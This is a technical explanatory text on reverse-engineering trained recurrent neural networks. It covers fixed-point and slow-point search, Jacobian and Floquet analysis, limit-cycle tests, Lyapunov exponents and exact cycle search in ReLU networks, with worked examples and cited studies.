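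A nearly exact vector field can still give poor long-run predictions. Trischler and D'Eleuterio (2015), in *Synthesis of recurrent neural networks for dynamical system simulation*, fitted a feedforward network to a vector field and converted it into a recurrent network. For a sufficiently large time constant, they bound the distance between the recurrent network's trajectory and the true one after time $T$ by

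$$\frac{2E}{L}\left(e^{LT} - 1\right),$$

where $E$ is the largest error in any arrow and $L$ limits how sharply the field changes from place to place. With $L = 1$ and $T = 5$, the bound is about 295 times the arrow error. They found much smaller errors in practice, as one would expect when the dynamics pull trajectories back to an attractor.

A model with extra dimensions can show whether the dynamics pull activity towards the plane itself. Luo and colleagues fitted versions of their rat model with more than two latent dimensions. The activity stayed mostly within a two-dimensional surface that was approximately an attractor, so the dynamics tended to return activity to it after small departures.

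## How do fixed points explain the flow?

A quiver plot shows movement on one plane, but a search for fixed points can cover the whole state space. Close to a fixed point, the dynamics are nearly linear, so one matrix describes how the state moves there. Sussillo and Barak proposed that these points and the linear dynamics around them could explain how a trained network does its task.

### Finding the points

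Running the network forward for long enough finds attracting fixed points, because the state settles at one unless it ends up on a cycle or becomes chaotic. Running the dynamics backward finds repelling fixed points. Neither method finds saddles, where small deviations grow in some directions and shrink in others. A forward run almost always escapes a saddle along the directions in which deviations grow. A backward run escapes too, because deviations that shrink in forward time grow in backward time.

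Sussillo and Barak turned the search into a minimisation. Let $v(h)$ be the velocity, which is $dh/dt$ in a continuous network and the update minus the state, $F(h,u) - h$, in a discrete one. They defined

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|v(h)|^2.$$

(They write the velocity as $F$, so their formula is $q(x) = \tfrac12 |F(x)|^2$.) This is the formula for the kinetic energy of an object with unit mass. The value of $q$ is zero at every fixed point, stable or not, and positive everywhere else. A minimisation program moves the state downhill on $q$ instead of along the network's own trajectory, so it can reach saddles as well as attractors.

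The full procedure is:

1. Run the trained network on its task and record the states it visits.
2. Pick a random subset of them as starting points.
3. Hold the input constant and minimise $q$ from each starting point.
4. Keep the end points where $q$ is below a tolerance, and merge duplicates.
5. Linearise the dynamics around each remaining point.

Starting from states the network visits focuses the search on the region that matters for the task, but it may still miss some fixed points. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) used only six starting states for each rhythm: the time-averaged state and five tiny perturbations of it. These may be enough to find a fixed point in the middle of the rhythm, but they could easily miss fixed points elsewhere.

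The same paper accepted points with $q$ below $10^{-10}$. Tolerances like this are hard to compare between papers because some papers leave out the factor of ½, and because $q$ is summed over units, so a larger network has a larger $q$ at the same speed per unit. The time step also changes $q$. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the discrete velocity is a fifth of the continuous one (measuring time in units of $\tau$), so $q$ is 25 times smaller.

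### What the Jacobian says about a fixed point

Let $\delta$ be a small deviation from a point $h^*$. A Taylor expansion of the velocity gives

$$v(h^* + \delta) = v(h^*) + J\delta + \text{terms in } \delta^2 \text{ and higher},$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the velocity at $h^*$. At a fixed point $v(h^*)$ is zero, so for small deviations $d\delta/dt \approx J\delta$. A deviation along an eigenvector of $J$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is multiplied by $e^{\lambda t}$. In discrete time we use the Jacobian of the update instead, and each step multiplies the deviation by the eigenvalue $\mu$.

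| Behaviour near the point | Continuous time | Discrete time |
|---|---|---|
| All deviations shrink (attractor) | every real part below 0 | every $\lvert\mu\rvert$ below 1 |
| All deviations grow (repeller) | every real part above 0 | every $\lvert\mu\rvert$ above 1 |
| Some shrink and some grow (saddle) | real parts of both signs | $\lvert\mu\rvert$ on both sides of 1 |
| Deviations rotate | complex pair; imaginary part gives radians per unit time | complex pair; angle gives radians per step |
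| Deviations persist, to first order | $\lambda = 0$ | $\mu = 1$ |

Sussillo and Barak illustrate the method with two variables:

$$\dot x_1 = (1 - x_1^2)\,x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_1/2 - x_2.$$

Both velocities are zero at $(0,0)$, $(1, \tfrac12)$ and $(-1, -\tfrac12)$. The Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -2x_1x_2 & 1 - x_1^2 \\ \tfrac12 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At $(1,\tfrac12)$ and $(-1,-\tfrac12)$ both eigenvalues are $-1$, so these points are attractors. At the origin the eigenvalues are about 0.37 and $-1.37$, so it is a saddle. In the linear approximation, a state that starts 0.001 from the origin along the growing direction takes about 19 time units to get a thousand times further away. Simulated trajectories therefore approach the saddle, turn, and end at one of the attractors. These trajectories are evidence of a saddle but don't show exactly where it is. Sussillo and Barak minimised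 $q$ starting from states on such trajectories, and two of the searches ended at the saddle.

A linear model of the dynamics around a fixed point is accurate only near that point. *Linear Analysis of RNN Dynamics*, a recorded tutorial (Pollock, 2020), notes that the linear model of an unstable point predicts exponential growth forever, whereas the real state may soon fall into another fixed point. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (Smith, Linderman and Sussillo, 2021) cites the Hartman–Grobman theorem, by which a nonlinear system near a fixed point behaves qualitatively like its linearisation. The theorem doesn't cover points with an eigenvalue exactly on the border between growth and decay, but a network that stores a continuous quantity needs eigenvalues at or very near that border.

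### The flip-flop: saddles between memories

For their first trained network, Sussillo and Barak extended the flip-flop task to three bits, each with its own input and output. The network had 1,000 units and had to hold $2^3 = 8$ memories. They recorded trajectories covering every switch between memories, drew 600 random states from these trajectories, and minimised $q$ starting from each state with the inputs off.

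The searches found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were attractors, one per memory. Two had four unstable directions each and no obvious role. The other 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. Trajectories that started just off these saddles ran to the memories on either side.

Three independent one-bit memories, each with two attractors and an unstable point between them, would together have $3^3 = 27$ fixed points, none with more than three unstable directions. The trained network's fixed points were arranged less regularly, with more than one saddle between some of the 12 pairs of memory states that differ by one bit.

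To check that the network used the saddles, Sussillo and Barak took one switch, from $(-1,-1,-1)$ to $(1,-1,-1)$, and raised the size of the input pulse in small steps from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the trajectory passed closer to a saddle before returning to the old memory, until the pulse was large enough for it to cross to the new one. This is better evidence than the saddle's position on a plot, because it comes from changing the input and observing the outcome. The plot of the first three principal components would also have been a poor guide to the pulses, because the pulses push the state in other directions.

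The saddle is only one point on the boundary between two memories. Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, point out that $q$ doesn't reveal the rest of it. They trained a neural network to approximate a function $\psi$ that grows exponentially along every trajectory:

$$\psi(x(t)) = \psi(x(0))\,e^{\lambda t}, \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

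A state on the boundary never reaches an attractor. If $\psi$ stays finite along that state's path, $\psi$ can't grow forever, so it must be zero from the start. For $\dot x = x - x^3$, which has attractors at $\pm 1$ and a boundary at 0, one solution is $\psi = x/\sqrt{|1-x^2|}$. In a 64-unit flip-flop network, the zeros of the learned function agreed well with the boundary found by simulation. In a 3-unit network, a push towards the nearest part of the boundary switched the memory, but a push of the same size directly towards the target memory did not.

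Eisenmann and colleagues compute the boundary directly for networks of ReLU units, which output $\max(0,x)$ and make the dynamics piecewise linear. They start from the stable eigenvectors at a saddle, along which activity moves towards it, and extend the boundary into neighbouring pieces by running sampled points backwards in time. This requires an invertible update rule.

### The sine-wave generator: a prediction from far away

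Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce sine waves at 51 target frequencies, from 0.1 to 0.6 radians per unit time. For each frequency, they found a fixed point in the middle of the loop that the state travels around. The four slowest rhythms also had a second fixed point outside the loop. Each central point had 198 stable directions and two unstable ones, whose eigenvalues formed a complex pair. Their imaginary part closely matched the target frequency in all 51 cases.

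This is surprising because the network never comes near the fixed point while it oscillates. A linear model around that point should be accurate only close to it, and here it predicts a spiral that grows without limit rather than a loop of a particular size.

Sussillo and Barak checked the linear model by comparing the linear and quadratic terms of the Taylor expansion along the trajectories. In all 51 cases the linear term was at least twice as large. That supports using the linear model at this distance, but a quadratic term up to half as large as the linear one is not negligible, and higher-order terms could matter too.

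A simple oscillator shows how the frequency can come out right when the linear model gets the loop wrong. In polar coordinates, let

$$\dot r = \mu r - r^3, \qquad \dot\theta = \omega.$$

The eigenvalues at the centre are $\mu \pm i\omega$, and their imaginary part gives the frequency exactly. When $\mu$ is positive, the state settles on a loop of radius $\sqrt\mu$, where the cubic term cancels the growth. This system has no quadratic term, so comparing the linear and quadratic terms would show no error in the linear approximation at any distance, even where the cubic term matters. The same concern applies to tanh units, whose quadratic term vanishes at zero activation. If the rotation speed depended on the radius, as in $\dot\theta = \omega + b r^2$, the frequency on the loop would be $\omega + b\mu$ instead of $\omega$. The eigenvalues therefore predict the frequency best when the instability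 is weak, and Sussillo and Barak described their central points as slightly unstable.

A nonlinear model can reproduce the loop that a linear model misses. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, analysed a 100-unit sine-wave generator whose unstable central fixed point had a complex pair of eigenvalues. They fitted a curved two-dimensional surface tangent to the unstable plane at that point, then fitted polynomial equations for the movement along the surface. This reduced model had an attracting limit cycle. With the input set for 1.9 Hz, it oscillated at 1.92 Hz and the full network at 1.91 Hz. The reduced model's normalised trajectory error was about 0.5, so it matched the frequency much better than the exact position over time.

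### Slow points and the moving average

A network can use a slow point instead of a true fixed point to remember something for the length of a trial. A slow point $h^*$ can also be a good place to linearise. The linear model is useful in a shell around $h^*$, where states are far enough away for the linear term of the Taylor expansion to exceed the constant term $v(h^*)$, but close enough for it to exceed the quadratic term.

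Slow points can also be what remains of fixed points that have disappeared. Sussillo and Barak give the example

$$\dot x_1 = x_2 - (x_1^2 + \tfrac14 + a), \qquad \dot x_2 = x_1 - x_2.$$

For $a < 0$ this system has two fixed points. They merge at $a = 0$ and vanish for $a > 0$, but $q$ keeps a local minimum at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12 + \tfrac a2)$, which the paper calls a ghost. The Jacobian there has eigenvalues 0 and $-2$ (the paper prints $-\sqrt2$ instead of $-2$). Trajectories therefore collapse onto a common path and drift slowly along it.

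Their third network, with 100 units, received pulses of random size between $-1$ and 1 and had to output the average of the last two. It therefore had to store two continuous numbers for up to 30 seconds. The search found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, with $q$ up to $10^{-4}$. Each point had two eigenvalues near zero, for movement along the sheet, and 98 that made deviations from the sheet decay quickly. The sheet also held two points with $q$ around $10^{-21}$, which they treated as fixed points but allowed might be ghosts. Over 1,000 seconds the state drifted along the sheet in a pattern that these two points organised, but it hardly drifted during a normal trial.

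Sussillo and Barak then tested whether linear pieces could replace the network. They collected 2,000 slow points and, at every time step, updated the state using the linear dynamics around the nearest one. The full network ran during the one-second pulse, and the linear substitute ran for the next 20 seconds. When a pulse arrives, the network must store the new value and move the previous one into the slot for the older value. The substitute's mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing the new value and 0.074 for moving the previous one, which correspond to typical errors of 0.08 and 0.27. The substitute captures the mechanism roughly, but an error of 0.27 is large for pulses between $-1$ and 1.

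The choice of tolerance affects which points count as slow. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) found about 1,000 slow points for each memory period and analysed the eigenvalues of the slowest 100. Marraffa and colleagues criticise such thresholds as subjective and look for the exact structure underneath. They examined a network that Driscoll and colleagues had trained to remember a direction, and found that its apparent ring of fixed points was a closed curve with only two fixed points, one stable and one unstable. Everywhere else on the curve, the state drifts slowly towards the stable point, so the network would eventually forget the direction, but not within a trial. Small changes to the weights would destroy a perfect ring of fixed points but not this arrangement, which may be why approximate rings are so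 common.

The broad layout of slow points can also be recovered from activity alone. In *JEDI*, Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues (2026) fitted networks to simulated activity from a network doing the same memory task. On principal-component plots, the fitted networks' slow points resembled the original network's, with a central point before the stimulus and an approximate ring afterwards.

### Which point, and for how long?

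The moving-average test shows two problems with explaining a network through local linear models. The analyst has to choose which point to expand around, and the nearest one may not be the best. Errors also build up, because each step starts from the slightly wrong state the last one produced. Smith and colleagues found that linear models of a standard trained network diverged when run for many steps. They had to restart the models from the true state at every step, as earlier work on sentiment networks with line attractors had done.

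Their solution was to train the linear description together with the network. An extra "expansion network" takes the current state $a_{t-1}$ of the linear model and returns a point $e_t$ to expand around. The model then updates its state by

$$a_t - e_t = J_h(e_t)\,(a_{t-1} - e_t) + J_u(e_t)\,(u_t - u^*),$$

where $J_h$ and $J_u$ are the recurrent network's Jacobians with respect to its state and its input, and $u^*$ is a reference input. Training rewards both systems for doing the task. It also penalises expansion points that aren't fixed points of the recurrent network, and differences between the two systems' states. The result is a switching linear model: linear at each step, with a matrix that changes as the expansion point changes.

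For a network of 100 gated units trained on a 3-bit flip-flop task, this model ran through whole trials on its own and still had a much lower error than the standard method, which started from the true state at every step. However, ordinary training gave stable memories with saddles between them, while joint training gave eight marginally stable points, typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. The same change occurred when joint training started from the weights of an ordinarily trained network.

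For an existing network, the method may therefore explain a different solution from the one the network uses. But in one task, where the network had to add up one of two noisy inputs and ignore the other, joint training left the fixed-point structure much the same. A cautious user would compare the fixed points before and after joint training.

### Inputs that keep changing

When the input changes at every step, the fixed points found by freezing it are useful only if the state reaches them quickly.

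Hannagan (2026), in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, looked for fixed points in the Continuous Thought Machine, an image classifier with 4,096 neurons that updates its state for 50 steps. Its image features stay the same, but a running memory of its own activity changes at each step. Hannagan froze the memory and repeatedly applied the resulting map, which converged to a fixed point for 3,055 of 3,072 combinations of image and step. The state nearly reached each fixed point in one step, but by then the change in memory had moved the fixed point. On average, the state was 41.4 units from the current fixed point and only 5.9 from the previous one.

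This is possible because the frozen map contracts strongly. Its largest eigenvalue had a median size of 0.15, so most deviations almost vanish within a few steps. Some grow first, since the map's eigenvectors are far from perpendicular and it could stretch a small deviation by a median factor of 3.2 in one step. A network that stores information in directions with eigenvalues near 1 would lag much further behind.

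### Exact fixed points in ReLU networks

ReLU networks avoid some of these difficulties. Each pattern of active and inactive units defines a region of state space, and within that region the update is exactly linear apart from a constant:

$$h(t+1) = A_\sigma h(t) + b, \qquad h^*_\sigma = (I - A_\sigma)^{-1} b.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the pattern, and the formula on the right gives the region's only possible fixed point, provided the inverse exists. If $h^*_\sigma$ lies inside the region, it is a fixed point of the network. Otherwise it is "virtual". The current state determines which linear model applies, so nobody has to choose an expansion point, and the search needs no speed tolerance.

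$P$ ReLU units can produce $2^P$ activation patterns. The SCYFI algorithm avoids checking them all by using each virtual fixed point to choose the next region to try. *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* reports that SCYFI's running time grows only linearly under some conditions, and that it finds saddles as well as stable and unstable points.

Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, use fixed points to simplify a trained network. Under their assumptions, each region holds at most one fixed point, so a network with $Q$ fixed points needs at least $Q$ regions and at least $\log_2 Q$ ReLU units. They first train a network that has ten ReLU units and whose other units are linear, and record which regions it visits. Then they look for ReLU units they can make linear. Making a unit linear merges neighbouring regions, and they rule out any change that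 would merge two regions with different fixed points. Finally, they retrain the smaller network while gradually replacing the chosen ReLU functions with linear ones.

On the 2-bit flip-flop, this produced a minimal network with four ReLU units in 92% of cases, compared with 48% for training a network of that size directly. On the 3-bit task, with six ReLU units, the rates were 78% and 29%. The successful networks had all the stable memories in the expected places. On the 3-bit task, however, they had only about 41% of the saddles expected from a regular grid, so the arrangement of saddles can apparently vary somewhat without preventing good performance.

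The method worked less well on some chaotic systems. For one with nine fixed points, the success rate rose only from 3% to 8%. Keeping the fixed points doesn't guarantee that the rest of the flow is preserved, and some regions without a fixed point may still be needed to guide trajectories. Tamura and Tanaka's smallest description of the Dadras system, which has five fixed points, used six regions.

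## How can one test whether a network has a limit cycle?

Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave generator had an unstable fixed point in the middle of each loop. States near such a point spiral outwards, but they could end up on a limit cycle, at another fixed point or in chaos. To find out which, we have to examine the loop itself.

### Which closed paths count

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Limit cycle* defines a limit cycle as an isolated, non-constant trajectory $\gamma$ with $\gamma(t+T) = \gamma(t)$ for some period $T > 0$. The cycle is attracting if every trajectory that starts close enough to $\gamma$ has a distance to $\gamma$ that goes to zero over time.

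According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, trajectories near a closed orbit in the plane can spiral towards it, spiral away from it or, if the orbit isn't isolated, be closed themselves. In more than two dimensions, a cycle can also attract nearby trajectories along some directions and repel them along others, which makes it a saddle cycle.

In a discrete-time network, the rhythm can be either a $k$-cycle, with $h = F^k(h)$ at each of its $k$ states, or a closed curve on which the state may never return to exactly the same point.

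### A worked example

Describe a two-unit state by its radius and angle, and let

$$r' = r + 0.1\,r(1 - r^2), \qquad \theta' = \theta + 30^\circ.$$

The radius grows if it is below 1 and shrinks if it is somewhat above 1. From $r = 0.5$, it reaches 0.893 after one revolution of 12 steps and 0.991 after two. From $r = 1.5$, it falls to 1.017 in one revolution. If $r = 1 + \varepsilon$ for a small deviation $\varepsilon$, then $r' \approx 1 + 0.8\,\varepsilon$. Each step therefore multiplies the deviation by about 0.8, and each revolution by about $0.8^{12} \approx 0.07$, so the circle $r = 1$ attracts nearby trajectories.

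A pure rotation, $r' = r$ with the same angle rule, has no limit cycle. A state that starts at radius 0.5 stays at that radius, and the same is true for any other radius, so every circle maps onto itself and none is isolated. But if we record one trajectory at $r = 1$ from each system, we get the same 12 states and the same principal components. To tell the systems apart, we have to start at a different radius.

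A linear model fitted to oscillating activity can't have a limit cycle, however well it fits. A linear system can oscillate forever only if the oscillation neither grows nor decays, and then it can do so at any amplitude. Its closed orbits therefore lie arbitrarily close to one another, whereas a limit cycle must be isolated from other closed orbits.

The example is a case of a standard form that Meijer (2019), in *Bifurcations of Maps*, gives for the birth of a closed curve around a fixed point:

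$$z' = z\,e^{i\theta_0}\,(1 + \alpha + d\,|z|^2),$$

where $z$ is a complex number that holds both coordinates. Setting $\alpha = 0.1$, $d = -0.1$ and $\theta_0 = 30^\circ$ gives the equations above. If $\alpha$ is negative, nearby states settle at the centre. As it rises past zero, a circle appears with radius $\sqrt{\alpha/|d|}$, and deviations from it shrink by a factor of $1 - 2\alpha$ per step. A newly formed cycle is therefore small and attracts weakly. At $\alpha = 0.001$, a deviation loses only about 2% of its size per revolution.

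Three systems can have the same attracting circle but move around it in steps of different sizes. With steps of exactly 30 degrees, every state on the circle repeats after 12 steps, so the circle consists of infinitely many 12-cycles. With steps of 31 degrees, a state repeats after 360 steps, or 31 revolutions. With steps of one radian, a state never repeats.

The angle can also lock. Suppose $\theta' = \theta + 30^\circ + \varepsilon \sin 12\theta$, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ radians, or about half a degree. States at 15, 45, 75 degrees and so on still advance by exactly 30 degrees, but they now form an attracting 12-cycle, and the distance to it from nearby states on the circle shrinks by a factor of 0.88 per step. States at 0, 30, 60 degrees and so on form a saddle 12-cycle, which repels nearby states along the circle. Meijer calls this phase-locking and shows how it appears and disappears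 as a parameter changes. A small change in a network's weights can thus turn a $k$-cycle into a curve on which the state never repeats, though the loop looks the same on a plot.

### Starting from many states

The simplest test is to hold the input constant, start the network from many states, discard the early part of each run and check whether the runs end on the same loop. The test needs only simulation, and it can quickly reveal a pure rotation, in which the loop depends on the starting state.

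The runs have to be long compared with the time deviations take to shrink. In the worked example, a deviation of 0.1 falls below $10^{-12}$ within ten revolutions. If it shrank by 1% per revolution, it would take about 2,500 revolutions to fall that far. A rhythm that dies out at that rate would lose only about a tenth of its size in ten revolutions, so it could easily be mistaken for a limit cycle on a plot of one trial.

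*Thermodynamic limit in learning period three* (2024) finds the period of an attractor in a trained one-variable map by looking for the smallest $n$ for which $n$ updates return the state to its starting value, within a relative error of $10^{-12}$. It usually tries values of $n$ up to 10 or 20. The 12-cycles in the worked example would pass this test with a limit of 20 but not 10. A loop with 31-degree steps would fail with either limit, so failing the test doesn't rule out an attracting closed curve.

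Each constant input needs its own test. *Recurrent neural chemical reaction networks trained to switch dynamical behaviours* (Dack, Plesa and Ouldridge, 2026) describes training recurrent networks built from simulated chemical reactions. One target system switched from a stable fixed point to a limit cycle when a parameter passed 2, but the trained network switched at about 2.14. At 2.1, the target therefore circles at a radius of about 0.32 while the network comes to rest.

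Coexisting cycles are easy to miss because a run from any one state can reveal at most one of them. Dack and colleagues also trained a network to have two attracting cycles. If a cycle's basin fills 5% of the region from which we draw starting states at random, the chance of missing it is 44% with 16 runs and less than 1% with 100.

Running a network forward in time also misses unstable cycles. Dack and colleagues trained a network to have such a cycle. If the update rule has an inverse, running the network backward turns a fully repelling cycle into an attracting one. This doesn't help with saddle cycles, because trajectories leave them both forward and backward in time.

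For continuous systems with only two state variables, the Poincaré-Bendixson theorem can replace a long simulation. If a trajectory stays in a bounded region and doesn't come arbitrarily close to a fixed point, it either is a closed orbit or approaches a limit cycle. So if the arrows along the edges of a ring-shaped region point into it, and the region has no fixed point, it must contain a closed orbit. The proof requires that trajectories in the plane can't cross, so the theorem doesn't apply to discrete updates or to the PC plane of a larger network, where a ring of inward arrows only suggests a closed orbit.

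### Pushing the state off the loop

A second test is to start the network on the loop, push its hidden state off it, and check whether the state returns to the loop. This is more informative than starting from random states because the researcher chooses the direction of the push. A thorough test also includes pushes out of the PC plane, since a saddle cycle can attract nearby states in every direction within the plane while repelling them in a direction outside it.

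The test should measure the distance from the state to the nearest point of the loop. Suppose that we push the state in the worked example from radius 1 to radius 1.2 and also turn it forward by 20 degrees. After one revolution the radius is back to about 1.01, but the state is still 20 degrees ahead, so it stays about 0.35 away from the undisturbed state at the same time step. If we compared the two runs step by step, we would wrongly conclude that the cycle doesn't attract. In the phase-locked version, the state ends up exactly 30 degrees ahead, so it visits the same 12 states one step early.

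Pushing the state slightly off the loop tests whether the loop attracts nearby states. A large push may carry the state into another basin of attraction, so a failure to return doesn't show that the loop is unstable. Both tests should run without noise, because some networks, such as those of Torre and colleagues, circle only while noise drives them.

### The Poincaré map and its multipliers

A Poincaré map replaces a whole trip round the loop with one step. This turns the question about a cycle into one about a fixed point:

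1. Choose a surface that the loop crosses, for example all states whose first principal component is zero. In a network with $N$ units this surface has $N - 1$ dimensions, so no information is lost.
2. Start at a state $x$ on the surface and run the network until it crosses the surface again in the same direction. Record all the coordinates of the new state, $P(x)$.
3. Solve $P(x) = x$. The solution lies on a closed orbit.
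4. Nudge $x$ slightly in each of the $N - 1$ directions within the surface, apply $P$, and collect the resulting changes in a matrix. Its eigenvalues are the Floquet multipliers.

If all the multipliers have magnitude below 1, the cycle attracts nearby trajectories. In the worked example, with the surface at angle zero, the only multiplier is 0.07. For the pure rotation it is 1, because $P(x) = x$ at every radius.

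For a $k$-cycle, we can multiply the Jacobians of the $k$ steps instead of using the surface. This gives $N$ multipliers, including an extra one for shifts along the loop. The extra multiplier is 1 for each 12-cycle in the original example and $0.88^{12} \approx 0.22$ for the attracting 12-cycle in the phase-locked version.

Unlike simulation, this method can locate unstable cycles, because a root-finding program can solve $P(x) = x$ whether or not the solution attracts. If we reverse the sign of the radial term in the example, so that $r' = r - 0.1\,r(1 - r^2)$, nearby trajectories leave the circle. The circle's multiplier is then $1.2^{12}$, or about 8.9, but the solver can still find the circle. The solver needs a starting guess, however, and a guess taken from simulated activity will usually lead to a cycle that attracts. The multipliers also describe only small deviations from a cycle,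 so they don't measure the size of its basin of attraction.

Because the network updates in discrete steps, its state usually jumps over the surface without landing on it. Researchers can interpolate between the states before and after the crossing, but a straight line between two points on a circle passes inside it. With steps of about 30 degrees, the interpolated radius can be up to 3.4% too small, an error larger than many of the deviations we would want to measure. Interpolation is more accurate for networks that take many small steps per revolution.

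### Periodic input

The methods so far assume constant input. If the input is itself a rhythm, the hidden state alone no longer determines the next one, because the same state moves differently at different points in the input's cycle. The solution is to add the input's phase $\varphi$ to the state:

$$h(t+1) = F(h(t), \sin\varphi(t)), \qquad \varphi(t+1) = \varphi(t) + \omega\,\Delta t.$$

The pair $(h, \varphi)$ follows one fixed rule, so it again makes sense to look for limit cycles. The natural surface for the Poincaré map is the set of states at one chosen phase. Applying the map then means running the network for one input period. If the period is a whole number of steps, this requires no interpolation.

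Pals, Macke and Barak (2024) used this approach in *Trained recurrent neural networks develop phase-locked limit cycles* on networks trained with recorded rat brain rhythms as input. For the analysis, they replaced the recordings with a pure sine wave, which has a well-defined phase. They had also restricted the connections to rank two, so two coordinates plus the input's phase described the whole state, and the Poincaré map acted on a plane. They followed trajectories from 16 starting states for 13 input cycles. The trajectories converged to two fixed points of the map, and the Floquet multipliers confirmed that both corresponded to attracting limit cycles.

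A rhythm can take more than one input period to repeat. If it takes two, it appears as a 2-cycle of the Poincaré map instead of a fixed point. If the ratio of its period to the input's is irrational, its crossings fill out a closed curve.

A network can have a cycle in this enlarged state space without being able to generate a rhythm by itself. For example, a single leaky unit, $h' = 0.8\,h + 0.2 \sin\varphi$, with an input that repeats every 20 steps, settles into the same oscillation from every starting state and returns to it after any perturbation, with a multiplier of $0.8^{20} \approx 0.01$. If the input is held constant, the unit comes to rest. Running the tests with both periodic and constant input distinguishes a driven oscillation from one the network generates itself.

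When the network's outputs affect its later inputs, as in a game, the cycle must also be consistent with the network's environment. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* keeps only cycles whose actions would produce the observations that drive them.

### Lyapunov exponents

Floquet multipliers require a closed orbit. Lyapunov exponents measure the average growth of small deviations along any trajectory, including one that never repeats. If a deviation has length $\delta_0$ at the start and $\delta_T$ after $T$ steps, its exponent over that time is

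$$\lambda_T = \frac{1}{T} \ln \frac{\delta_T}{\delta_0}.$$

For a $k$-cycle with multiplier $\mu$, the exponent approaches $\ln|\mu| / k$. In the worked example, the exponent is $\ln 0.8 \approx -0.22$ per step for changes in radius and zero for changes in angle.

A network with $N$ state variables has $N$ Lyapunov exponents. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (Engelken, Wolf and Abbott, 2020) describes a standard way to compute them. The method starts with $N$ perpendicular directions and multiplies them by the Jacobian at each step. This would eventually turn them all towards the direction of fastest growth, so every few steps a QR decomposition makes them perpendicular again. The decomposition also gives the factor by which each direction has stretched, and the exponents are the averages of the logarithms of these factors.

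| Long-run behaviour | Lyapunov exponents |
|---|---|
| Attracting fixed point | all negative |
| Attracting $k$-cycle in a discrete network | all negative |
| Attracting limit cycle in continuous time, or an attracting closed curve that never repeats | one zero, the rest negative |
| Attracting ring of fixed points | one zero, the rest negative |
| Two independent rhythms with unrelated periods | two zeros, the rest negative |
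| Chaos | at least one positive |

The zero exponent comes from shifts along the cycle, which neither grow nor shrink. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023) describes this as preserving a difference in phase, and notes that each additional independent cycle adds another zero exponent.

Papers differ in how they interpret the signs of the Lyapunov exponents. *Lyapunov-Guided Representation of Recurrent Neural Network Performance* (2022) takes all-negative exponents to mean a fixed point, and zero exponents to mean a limit cycle or a path that never repeats. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) takes a negative largest exponent to mean a fixed point or a limit cycle, and one near zero to mean that the network is at the edge of chaos. For discrete networks, the first interpretation would misclassify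 an attracting $k$-cycle as a fixed point. The second allows for $k$-cycles, but could classify a network as being at the edge of chaos when its state moves regularly around a closed curve. The exponents also can't distinguish a limit cycle from a ring of fixed points, but checking whether the state moves will.

Every estimate covers a finite time, so an exponent whose true value is zero is never estimated as exactly zero. Suppose we start the worked example at radius 0.5 and include the approach to the circle. As the radius doubles, so does the distance between two states at slightly different angles. After 100 steps, the estimate for that direction is $\ln 2 / 100 \approx 0.007$, a positive value that could suggest weak chaos. Discarding the early steps removes this error. Engelken and colleagues recommend letting both the state and the set of directions settle before averaging.

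*Complexity without chaos* (2012) estimated the largest Lyapunov exponent from the distance between original and perturbed runs. Before training, ten networks had a mean exponent of 7.1 per second in response to the input chosen for training. After training, the mean was 0.05 during the trained period, with a standard error of 0.45. The networks had only learned to follow one path stably for a limited time, so an exponent near zero is not enough to show a limit cycle. After the trained period, eight networks became chaotic and two entered limit cycles. The two cycles could not be detected from the mean exponent for this later period, which was 2.75.

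### Exact search in piecewise-linear networks

For ReLU networks, algebra can replace simulation. SCYFI, the algorithm that the previous section described for fixed points, comes from Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, and also finds $k$-cycles. If we guess which units are active at each of the $k$ steps, every step becomes linear, with matrices $A_1, \dots, A_k$. Going once round the cycle then gives

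$$z^* = (I - A_k \cdots A_1)^{-1} c,$$

where $c$ collects the constant terms. As with fixed points, the solution is real only if its states have the activity pattern we guessed.

For example, suppose a single unit has the update $z' = 0.5\,z - 2\max(0, z) + 1$, which equals $-1.5\,z + 1$ for positive $z$ and $0.5\,z + 1$ otherwise. To find a 2-cycle, we first guess that $z$ is positive and then negative. Substituting the first rule into the second gives $z = -0.75\,z + 1.5$, so the two states are 0.857 and $-0.286$. Their signs match the guess, and the multiplier is $-1.5 \times 0.5 = -0.75$, so the cycle is attracting. If we guess negative twice, the solution is 2, which has the wrong sign. If we guess positive twice, we get the unstable fixed point 0.4, which isn't a 2-cycle.

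With $M$ ReLU units, there are about $2^{Mk}$ possible guesses for a $k$-cycle, or more than $10^{36}$ for a 12-cycle in a ten-unit network. SCYFI uses the same method as for fixed points to avoid trying them all. In two-unit networks, the number of guesses it needed to find a first cycle grew only about linearly with $k$.

The search finds cycles whether or not they attract, and it can find several in one network. For example, a two-unit network had an attracting 2-cycle and an attracting 3-cycle, each with its own basin of attraction. Eisenmann and colleagues also trained a network on the membrane voltage of a rodent neuron and found a stable 39-cycle that corresponded to the neuron's regular spiking.

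Non-attracting cycles matter because they can separate basins of attraction. In later work on basin boundaries, Eisenmann and colleagues showed two-dimensional maps in which the states converging to a saddle 3-cycle or 4-cycle formed the edge of a fixed point's basin. In a network trained on recordings from a cortical neuron, they found a spiking 38-cycle and a stable fixed point, with a saddle point between them. The basin boundary came within about 2.3 units of the cycle's lowest point and within 1.2 units of the fixed point, so a smaller push could start the spiking from the fixed point than could stop it from the cycle's lowest point.

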